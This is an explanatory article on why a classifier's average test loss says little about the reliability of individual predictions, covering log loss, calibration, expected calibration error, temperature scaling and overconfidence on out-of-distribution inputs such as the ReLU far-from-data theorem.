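# Why test loss is a poor measure of a neural network's uncertainty

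## Test loss, confidence and the uncertainty of a single prediction

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural-network classifier usually outputs a probability for every class, and its developers usually judge it by its test loss. To compute the test loss, they set labelled examples aside before training, run the trained network on them, and average a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. A low test loss is good evidence that the network will do well on average on more data of the same kind, but a person who has to act on one prediction needs to know how reliable that prediction is. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who cares how reliable a medical test result is for her, and she cannot learn this from an average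 over all patients.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are all positive and sum to one. The largest of them is the network's confidence.

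The softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The exponential turns small gaps into large odds, so a lead of 7 over another class means odds of about 1,100 to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many confident mistakes to this fast growth, because a small change in the logits can greatly change the output.

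A classifier must also divide all its probability among a fixed set of classes, whatever the input. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, imagine a zip-code reader that receives a picture of a bug splattered across the page. Its only outputs are scores for the ten digits, which must still sum to one. An eleventh class for "none of the above" would be hard to train, because the network would have to learn it from examples and developers rarely have data that represent everything that might fall into it.

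### Log loss as a proper score

Log loss, or cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. It is infinite for a probability of zero, so a few badly missed examples can dominate an average, as *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) points out.

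For each example, the formula uses only the probability given to the true class, but the average loss over many examples also depends on the other probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues compare the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which both have a loss of 0.22 on an example of class 1. If 80% of such inputs belong to class 1 and 20% to class 2, the first prediction has an average loss of 0.50 and the second 0.64, because the second gives class 2 a probability of only 0.1.

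The same thing holds in general. Write q for the true class probabilities at an input and p for the predicted ones. The expected log loss then splits into two sums:

−Σ qₖ ln pₖ = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ + Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / pₖ)

The sum just after the equals sign is the entropy of q, which does not depend on p. The last sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. So only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and *On loss functions and regret bounds for multi-category classification* (2020) credits the logarithmic score to Good in 1952. Counting mistakes is a weaker test because, with two classes, the zero-one loss is the same for two forecasts on the same side of one half, such as 0.51 and 0.99, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains.

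However, propriety means only that true probabilities minimise the expected loss over some population of inputs. If an input never occurs in that population, the network could output anything for it without changing the expected loss.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The *test loss* is the average log loss on held-out labelled examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. It is one number for the whole network, and computing it requires labels.

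The *per-example loss* is the log loss on one input. Computing it requires that input's label, and once the label is known, a warning about the prediction is no longer useful.

The *self-entropy* is also computed for a single input, but it needs no label. It is the expected loss if the label were drawn at random according to the network's own output probabilities. For log loss, this is the entropy of the output, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. The name comes from *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025), which defines the self-entropy for two classes and uses it as a baseline that any more elaborate method of forecasting the loss on an input ought to beat.

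Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the self-entropy is the best estimate of the expected loss, judged by the model's own probabilities, if the model was meant to approximate the source of the labels and squared error is the right way to judge the estimate. Even when both conditions hold, the estimate can be inaccurate, because a model with wrong probabilities yields a wrong self-entropy and the calculation doesn't reveal the error. They conclude that a model's uncertainty alone doesn't reliably show whether the model can be trusted, and that some check against outside data is crucial.

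A useful uncertainty measure must therefore give a value for each input, be available before the label is known, and indicate high uncertainty when the input is unlike anything in the training data. The test loss fails the first requirement because it is the same for every input. The self-entropy and the confidence meet the first two with almost no extra computation, which is why people use them, but they have trouble meeting the third.

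### A worked example

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses, and one photograph produces the logits 8, 1 and 0.

| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Loss if this is the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 2980.96 | 0.9988 | 0.0012 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.0009 | 7.0012 |
| Horse | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 8.0012 |

The confidence is 0.9988. Weighting the three losses by their probabilities gives a self-entropy of about 0.010. The maximum for three classes is ln 3, or about 1.1. The loss is tiny if the photograph shows a cat, as predicted, but more than 700 times the self-entropy if it shows a horse.

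If the photograph instead shows a bicycle, it has no correct label and therefore no loss. An annotator whose form offers only the three animals could force a label on it, and the loss would be about 0.001, 7 or 8, depending on the label. None of these values measures how little basis the network has for its prediction. The confidence and self-entropy are still 0.9988 and 0.010, because they depend only on the logits, so a cat and a bicycle with the same logits get the same values. The test loss could not have given a warning either, because the held-out photographs were all of cats, dogs and horses.

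### Unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous ones

The bicycle is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) lists new classes, corrupted data and different domains as the usual cases, and *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that some studies include known classes in a different representation. A charcoal drawing of a horse would be OOD for the network above, but it belongs to a known class, so the network may still classify it correctly, and anyone who knows the label can compute the loss. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020) studies inputs of this kind, such as a dog of a breed absent from training, and reports that very confident wrong predictions are much more common on them than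 on familiar inputs.

A borderline input lies near the boundary between classes, or has a label that people dispute. A blurred photograph of an animal that could be a small horse or a large dog is borderline even if it comes from the same source as the training photographs.

These two sorts of input roughly match two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with unlimited data because the input itself is ambiguous, while epistemic uncertainty could be removed with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate them with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give 50% to each answer in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary and have no similar way to settle the coin toss. A single probability vector does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it.

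For log loss, the identity above makes the distinction exact. The entropy of q is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have at that input, and the divergence is the extra loss caused by the network's imperfections. Paplhám and colleagues call this extra loss the regret and treat it as the epistemic part. Silva Filho and colleagues calculate both parts for ten examples with known true probabilities. Their model has a mean log loss of 1.12, of which 0.64 is irreducible and 0.48 epistemic. Normally q is unknown, and a dataset with one label per input does not supply it. Paplhám and colleagues therefore use images that many people have labelled, and take the spread of answers as a stand-in for q. Even this would not help with the bicycle, because no q over cats, dogs and horses makes sense for it.

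The terms are less settled than the definitions suggest. Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the network can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data record one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the network's parameters after training. Bickford Smith and colleagues call the whole scheme incoherent as people now use it, because researchers use "epistemic" for measures of density, information and variance, which need not agree. Their objection seems right as a warning about formulas, but it matters less for the practical question of whether more data of the right kind would help with this input.

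### Calibration and AUROC

A network is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the predictions it makes at a confidence of 0.9 are right. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that calibration can be judged only from a large and varied set of forecasts, not from a single one. They also describe a stricter form, in which the whole probability vector matches the class frequencies among the inputs that receive it. Under that form, the self-entropy equals the average loss of those inputs, because p equals q for the group and the divergence is zero. This equality holds for the group's average, and any one input may still be a horse with a loss of 8.

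Calibration also does not necessarily carry over to new kinds of data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compares six algorithms, four of them based on deep learning, on synthetic data. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four deep-learning methods consistently signalled a lack of evidence on out-of-distribution points.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates bad cases from good ones. It is the chance that the score ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Bad" can mean misclassified or OOD, which Hendrycks and Gimpel treat as separate problems. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can be high even when the confidence values are far too high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its confidence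 averaged 91%. Using low confidence to detect the noise still gave an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits mostly received even higher confidence. AUROC also ignores how common bad cases are, so it can mislead when they are much rarer than good ones.

### The order of the work

Someone judging a trained network's prediction can start with what the average test loss hides, then check how the network's confidence behaves on inputs unlike the training data. A doubtful input may be ambiguous or unfamiliar, and the difference matters because more training data helps only with unfamiliar inputs. The next step is to choose a signal of uncertainty. It can come from a loss predictor (a second model that estimates the per-example loss without seeing the label), a score computed from the one trained network, or the disagreement among several networks that fit the data equally well. Generative and language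 models need separate treatment because they have a loss that requires no label. The last step is to compare the candidate scores on suitable data and set a threshold for acting on them, which also makes it clearer what the test loss is still useful for.

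## What an average test loss hides

Even when every new input comes from the same source as the training data, networks with the same test loss can differ greatly in how much they help a person judge a single prediction.

### Label noise and model error

The expected log loss averaged over all inputs is also the sum of two terms, the average entropy of the true class probabilities q and the average divergence between q and the predicted probabilities p. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, call the entropy, which comes from label noise, irreducible and the divergence reducible.

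An average test loss is the sum of the labels' entropy and the network's own error, and it does not show how large either part is. Take a task with two classes and a test loss of 0.20. If the more likely class has a true probability of 0.95 at every input, the entropy alone is 0.199, so the network is about as good as any network can be and more work on it would gain little. If every input has only one possible label, the entropy is zero and the whole 0.20 comes from wrong or underconfident predictions, so a better network could lower the loss a lot.

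### Calibration and sharpness

Even when q is unknown, test labels reveal part of the reducible loss. Collect all the inputs that receive the same prediction p, and write c for the class frequencies among them. With KL(a‖b) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a and b, the expected loss is a sum of three averages:

expected loss = average KL(c‖p) + average KL(q‖c) + average entropy of q

*Beyond calibration* (2022) divides test loss into the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. The grouping loss arises when a network gives the same prediction to inputs whose true probabilities differ.

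A network can have no calibration loss and still be useless for telling the classes apart. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) describes two equally common kinds of input, one belonging to class 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all inputs belong to class 1. Its log loss is 0.69, of which 0.33 is irreducible and 0.37 is grouping loss, the extra loss from treating the two kinds alike.

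*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls the sum of the grouping and irreducible parts the refinement error. This is the loss that would remain after replacing every prediction p with the matching frequencies c. The paper defines sharpness as the loss of a model that always outputs the overall class frequencies, minus the refinement error. The constant 0.5 model has a sharpness of zero. Silva Filho and colleagues give "sharpness" as an older name for the refinement loss itself, so whether a high value is good depends on which definition a paper uses.

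Each part of the loss has a different remedy. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that adjusting the output probabilities after training can remove only the calibration loss. Lowering the grouping loss requires a model that retains more information from the input, and lowering the irreducible loss requires richer inputs or better data. Labelled test examples are enough to estimate the calibration loss and the refinement error, but separating grouping loss from label noise requires q or a proxy for it.

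### Three classifiers with the same loss

Suppose three classifiers label the same 100 test inputs, with two equally common classes. Classifier A has a confidence of 0.95 on every input and is right 95 times. Classifier B has a confidence of 0.992 on every input and is right 96 times. Classifier C has a confidence of 0.999 on 71 inputs and gets them all right. On the other 29, it gives each class a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random.

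| Classifier | Confidence | Expected number right | Test loss | Calibration loss | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 on all | 95 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.199 |
| B | 0.992 on all | 96 | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 |
| C | 0.999 on 71, 0.5 on 29 | 85 or 86 | 0.202 | 0.001 | 0.201 |

A is calibrated, so a user can rely on the 5% error rate its confidence implies. B makes the fewest mistakes, but its real error rate of 4% is five times the 0.8% its confidence implies. Neither helps a user decide which predictions to check, because each gives all its predictions the same confidence.

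Only C separates doubtful predictions from safe ones. It makes no mistakes outside its 29 uncertain inputs, which helps if a person can take those over, but it makes about three times as many mistakes as A if it has to answer every time. The best classifier therefore depends on whether someone is available to handle the doubtful cases, which the test loss of 0.20 does not take into account.

The decomposition distinguishes B from the other two, but it hardly distinguishes A from C, which both have almost no calibration loss and a sharpness of 0.49. These quantities are also averages, so a small doubt about every input can affect them as much as complete doubt about some inputs. A and C do differ in AUROC, which here measures how well low confidence picks out mistakes. It is 0.5 for A and B, whose confidence never varies, and about 0.91 for C.

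### Borderline inputs

In practice, label noise is uneven. People would agree on how to label most photographs but be unsure about a few. For example, two classes might really be equally likely for a photograph, and one model might give one of them a probability of 0.99 while another model gives each 0.5.

The test set contains one label for this photograph. The overconfident model's loss is 0.01 if the label agrees with its prediction and 4.6 if it doesn't, an average of 2.31. The model that gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 either way. So half the time, the overconfident model gets a loss almost 70 times lower by luck, even though its probabilities are badly wrong.

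Averaging does correct for this kind of luck. Over ten such photographs, the overconfident model has the lower total loss only if at most one label contradicts its prediction, which happens about 1% of the time. The average loss on a test set with many borderline inputs will therefore penalise a network that is overconfident on them, but it will not show which inputs those were. The same noise affects a second model trained to predict the loss, because the recorded loss on this photograph is always either 0.01 or 4.6, while the model should learn the expected loss of 2.31.

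### When people dispute the label

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, deer and truck. The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and some lie close to a class boundary. CIFAR-10H holds 511,400 judgments from 2,571 online workers, or about 51 per image.

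The researchers then measured the log loss of several networks in two ways, against the dataset's single label and against the full spread of human answers. They compared networks trained only on ordinary labels with copies that received further training (fine-tuning) on either single labels or the human answers. Two of the architectures, DenseNet and VGG, gave these results:

| Network | Fine-tuning | Loss against single labels | Loss against human answers |
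|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | None | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet | Single labels | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| DenseNet | Human answers | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| VGG | None | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| VGG | Single labels | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| VGG | Human answers | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The DenseNet fine-tuned on single labels has a lower ordinary test loss than the one fine-tuned on human answers, but its loss against those answers is almost twice as high. Ordinary test loss and loss against the human answers are identical on any image where all the workers chose the dataset's label, so the whole gap between 0.14 and 0.59 comes from images where at least one worker chose a different label.

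A DenseNet fine-tuned on single labels drawn at random from the human answers did as well as one fine-tuned on the full label distributions, with a loss of 0.31. This fits the theory, since the average log loss over labels drawn from a distribution equals the loss against the distribution itself. When Peterson and colleagues trained networks from scratch in separate experiments, those trained on human answers were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

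The human answers are an imperfect estimate of the true q. With 51 judgments, an even split has a sampling error of about 7 percentage points. Stray clicks also matter, because log loss penalizes confident networks heavily. If a network gives a class a probability of 0.0003, one worker in 51 who picks that class adds about 0.16 to the loss on that image. Some of the gap in the table probably comes from carelessness rather than ambiguity, although the researchers removed 14 workers who failed attention checks.

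*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports that the creators of CIFAR-10 searched the internet for each class name, shrank the images and asked people to filter out mistakes, whereas the CIFAR-10H workers saw only the shrunken images. An original label may therefore carry information that the small image has lost. That information doesn't help a network that sees the same small image, but it means the two sets of labels measure slightly different things.

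*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) adds the objection that collecting new answers can also correct wrong labels, so some of the reported gain in accuracy may be unrelated to uncertainty. After controlling for such corrections, it still finds that networks trained on human answers match human uncertainty better than networks trained on single labels.

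### Expected calibration error

Most developers have only one label per input, and they usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it from a set of labelled examples that the network has not trained on. They record the confidence of each prediction and whether it was right, and sort the predictions by confidence into 15 bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, ignoring its sign. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

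ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into three bins. The first holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 98%, of which 94% are right. The second holds 300 with an average confidence of 85%, of which 80% are right, and the third holds 100 with an average confidence of 60%, of which 58% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 2% = 4.1%.

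For the three classifiers above, the ECE is zero for A, 3.2% for B and close to zero for C, so, like the calibration loss, it barely distinguishes A from C. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. If a network has a confidence of 0.85 on every image but is right on 70% of the dogs and all of the cats, an equal mix of the two gives an accuracy of 85%, and the ECE shows no gap.

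The estimate also depends on the binning. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions instead of 15 bins of equal width, and they warn that ECE estimates can be strongly biased. Two published ECE figures are comparable only if the researchers computed them the same way.

Disputed labels cause a different problem, because ECE normally counts a prediction as right if it matches the majority answer. Suppose people split 60/40 on every input in some group, and a network correctly gives the more popular class 0.6. The network's prediction matches the majority answer every time, so ECE makes it look underconfident by 40 percentage points. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against the majority answer is unsound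 on such tasks. They propose comparing the network's output with the human answers on each input, using class frequencies, class ranking and entropy.

### Temperature scaling

A network that is overconfident in a consistent way is easy to correct. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend, changes one number and leaves the trained network alone:

1. Run the network on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training, and save the logits.
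2. Divide all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, and apply the softmax as usual.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest log loss on the validation set.
4. Use that same T for every later prediction.

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. For the photograph with logits 8, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, dividing by a temperature of 2 gives logits of 4, 0.5 and 0. The confidence falls from 0.9988 to 0.954, and the loss if the animal is really a horse falls from 8.0 to 4.0. The temperature takes a fraction of a second to fit, and it never changes the predicted class or the accuracy, because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order.

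The effect on ECE can be large. Guo and colleagues report that it fell from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, it fell from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections did not do better on the image datasets. One that fits a matrix of parameters raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small validation set.

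Temperature scaling cannot add information about individual inputs. Using a temperature of about 1.5 on classifier B lowers its confidence from 0.992 to 0.96 and its test loss from 0.201 to 0.168. B is then calibrated and has a clearly lower loss than A or C, but it is still as confident in its four mistakes as in its 96 correct answers. The method also assumes that new inputs resemble the validation set, so a good fit on that set doesn't guarantee a good fit on different inputs.

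### When the loss rises and the error falls

The best-known evidence that loss can get worse while accuracy improves comes from the same 2017 work. Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test loss rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and the extra confidence carries over to test inputs that it gets wrong.

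A two-class network that is wrong on 29% of inputs and always has a confidence of 0.80 has a test loss of 0.63. If its error falls to 27% and its confidence rises to 0.95, its loss rises to 0.85. The loss is higher even though the network chooses the right class more often, because its probabilities are less accurate.

Guo and colleagues found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. They did not claim that these differences caused the higher ECE. Their finding led to a widespread belief that modern networks are overconfident, but the networks they tested are now about a decade old.

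When Berta and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the two parts of its total loss, calibration loss and refinement error, reached their lowest points at different times, and neither was at its lowest when the total was. They suggest stopping training when the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest, because that loss mostly tracks refinement, and correcting the calibration afterwards. On three image datasets, this gave a lower final test loss than the usual practice of stopping at the lowest raw validation loss and then scaling. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets they tried, but the results on small ones were noisy.

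### Calibration of newer networks

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. These included vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use the convolutional layers of earlier image networks. Within a family, larger models were more accurate but tended to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar data.

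The amount of training data did not explain the differences. When Minderer and colleagues increased a network's pretraining data from 1.3 million images to 300 million, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.9%. They speculate that architecture matters more.

More recent studies are narrower and do not settle how well calibrated the networks of 2026 are in general. In 2025, Berta and colleagues still significantly reduced test loss with temperature scaling, but on image networks of an older, convolutional type. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) examines a convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10H, and computes ECE against labels sampled from the human answers. A form of temperature scaling fitted to softened majority labels reduced the ECE from 4.3% to 1.6% for the convolutional network and from 4.5% to 2.4% for the transformer. Using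 a newer architecture therefore does not remove the need to measure calibration on the network in use, preferably with several labels per input where people are likely to disagree.

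## Checking confidence on inputs unlike the training data

Test loss and expected calibration error do not measure a network's confidence on photographs from a new kind of camera, or on pictures of things that belong to none of its classes. Researchers can measure that confidence without labels by running the network on such inputs and recording its output. The result depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs they choose, so it helps to know beforehand what makes confidence rise or fall on them.

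### Two networks with the same test loss

Inputs that never occur do not affect the expected loss, so two networks can have the same loss and behave very differently on inputs unlike their training data.

Suppose each input is a single number x, all training and test inputs lie between −1 and 1, and there are two classes. In network A, the logit of the first class exceeds the logit of the second by 2x for every x. Network B has the same gap when |x| is at most 1.5, but its gap shrinks to zero as |x| rises from 1.5 to 3 and stays at zero beyond that. A and B give identical outputs on every training and test input, so no measurement on the test set can distinguish them. At x = 5, however, A has a confidence of 0.99995 and B has a confidence of 0.5.

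Ordinary training is more likely to produce something like A. B needs extra bends in a region without data, and no training example rewards the network for adding them. For positive x, A's confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), which gives these values:

| x | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence at a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
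| 10 | 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.99995 |

An input at x = 5 is five times as far from zero as the farthest training input, yet A is more confident about it than about any training input. Using low confidence to detect inputs beyond x = 1 would give an AUROC of 0, because A is more confident about all of those inputs than about any training input. Temperature scaling does not fix this. With a temperature of 2, confidence still reaches 0.99995, but at x = 10 instead of x = 5, and it also falls at x = 1, where the network has evidence.

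### The ReLU theorem

Many networks behave like A far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The proof has four steps:

1. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies the ReLU. As long as the same units stay positive, the whole network amounts to one matrix multiplication plus constants. The space of inputs therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and in each region the logits are Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise affine.
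2. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx form a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
3. In that last region, the logit of each class is a straight-line function of α. The class with the steepest slope overtakes the others, and from then on its lead over each of them grows steadily with α.
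4. The confidence is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As the leads grow, the exponentials shrink towards zero and the confidence tends to 1.

So for almost every input x, some multiple of x reaches a confidence of 0.99, a larger multiple reaches 0.9999, and so on. The predicted class may have nothing to do with what the input shows.

The theorem's one condition is that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Identical rows would give two classes the same slope in every direction, so the gap between them would stop growing, as it does in network B beyond x = 3. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. If it fails in some region, the theorem still applies to points in the other regions, and they consider it an open question how training could make the condition fail in all the outer regions. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions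 in which two classes tie exactly.

The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, the usual kinds of pooling, and the "leaky" variant of the ReLU. It does not cover transformers, because attention layers are not piecewise affine. Where the result applies, rescaling the output with a fixed temperature after training cannot solve the problem. For any such temperature and any confidence threshold below 1, some inputs far enough from the training data will still exceed the threshold.

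### The contrast with radial-basis networks

Log loss alone does not cause high confidence far from the data. A radial basis function (RBF) network trained with the same loss does the opposite. Its logit for class k is a weighted sum over the training inputs x₁, …, x_N:

fₖ(x) = Σ wₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Each term shrinks toward zero as x moves away from the training input xₗ, and γ sets how quickly. Far from all the training inputs, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

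Hein and colleagues also work out how far is far enough. Write r for the distance from x to the nearest training input and W for the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Every probability is within ε of 1/K as soon as

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(W / ln(1 + Kε))

With two classes, γ = 1 and W = 10, a distance of 2.5 is enough to bring both probabilities to between 0.49 and 0.51. According to the paper, obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks is a very important open problem.

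### From magnified inputs to valid images

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum. Multiplying a photograph's pixel values by 10, for example, takes them outside this range. The theorem therefore does not guarantee high confidence on any valid image, and experiments are needed to measure how far this tendency extends to them.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that gave a confidence of 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It was 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. After they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset, still had a confidence above 95%.

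Multiplying the random pixel values by 8 pushes almost nine in ten of them to the maximum. The resulting images show that valid images with no content can get very high confidence, but a camera is unlikely to produce images like these.

### Confidence on other datasets

A more realistic check is to run a network on a dataset unrelated to its task. Hein and colleagues trained one ordinary network on each of the four datasets and recorded each network's average confidence on its own test images, on other datasets and on noise. They made the noise by either shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, and then blurring the result.

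| Trained on | Test error | Own test images | Another dataset | Blurred noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.82 (handwritten letters) | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | 3.5% | 0.98 | 0.73 (CIFAR-10) | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.9% | 0.95 | 0.80 (SVHN) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.0% | 0.75 | 0.57 (SVHN) | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The MNIST network misclassifies one digit in 200, but its average confidence on handwritten letters is 0.82. The CIFAR-10 network, which was trained only on animals and vehicles, has a confidence of 0.80 on house numbers. The test error does not indicate either result.

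Still, confidence is lower on every unrelated dataset than on the network's own test images, so it carries some information. Using low confidence to separate the CIFAR-10 network's test images from house numbers gives an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepts 78% of the house numbers.

For the last column of the table, Hein and colleagues searched for noise images that make the network confident. They started from a noise image and changed each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 200 small steps that raised the network's confidence. The resulting images still look like noise, but all four networks are almost completely certain about them. When low confidence is used to detect noise, the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 network drops from 0.83 to 0.04.

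*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) presented "fooling images", which are unrecognisable to people but which networks classify with high confidence. People are unlikely to come across such images by accident, so they matter mainly where someone has a reason to deceive the network. They also show that moderate confidence on ordinary noise does not guarantee moderate confidence on nearby images.

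Average confidence depends on details of the noise and the training. Hendrycks and Gimpel found 91% for a digit classifier on noise, while the table shows 46% for a different network on blurred noise. Their 2016 work made low confidence the standard baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues also trained all their networks with weight decay, which is known to reduce overconfidence. Published figures are therefore a poor substitute for measuring confidence on the network in use, especially because these networks are small by today's standards and predate the transformers that now compete with convolutional networks on images.

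### Why confidence often falls on unrelated images

Low softmax confidence can warn that an input is unlike the training data, which it couldn't do if networks simply became more confident away from that data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, report that softmax confidence detects unrelated datasets with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, and that methods designed for the purpose typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. They offer two reasons why it works this well.

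One factor is the arrangement of the classes in the last layer, which compares the input's final features, a list of numbers z, with a weight vector for each class. Log loss is lowest when the weight vectors point as far apart as possible, and trained networks come close to this arrangement. It leaves a large region between the classes where confidence is low.

To test whether this matters, Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three of the MNIST digits, with the class vectors either fixed in various positions or left free to train. Every arrangement reached a test accuracy of about 99.5%. Only the networks with evenly spread or trained vectors were good at detecting pictures of clothing, and the others also had a higher log loss on the digits. In this case, the loss on digits alone was enough to show a difference between the networks that could not be seen in their accuracy.

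The other reason is that a deep network works like a filter. Its later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes, such as the loop of a 6. An unrelated image rarely contains these features, or contains them in odd combinations. Pearce and colleagues condense this into a simplified formula for the confidence among K classes:

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−s(1/(K − 1) + c)))

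Here s is the length of z, which measures how strongly the final features respond, and c is the cosine of the angle between z and the nearest class vector, which measures how familiar the combination of features is. With ten classes, s = 10 and c = 1 give a confidence of 0.9999. A weaker response in an equally familiar combination, with s = 3 and c = 1, gives 0.76. If s stays at 3 but the combination is unusual, with c = 0.5, the confidence is 0.41. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes perfectly spread classes.

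In a second experiment, Pearce and colleagues tested the filter on a much larger range of inputs. They shrank the digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and ran it on more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but had features that resembled the digits.

### Drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to approach the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction that does not depend on the input. For a classifier trained with log loss, this constant is the share of each class in the training data.

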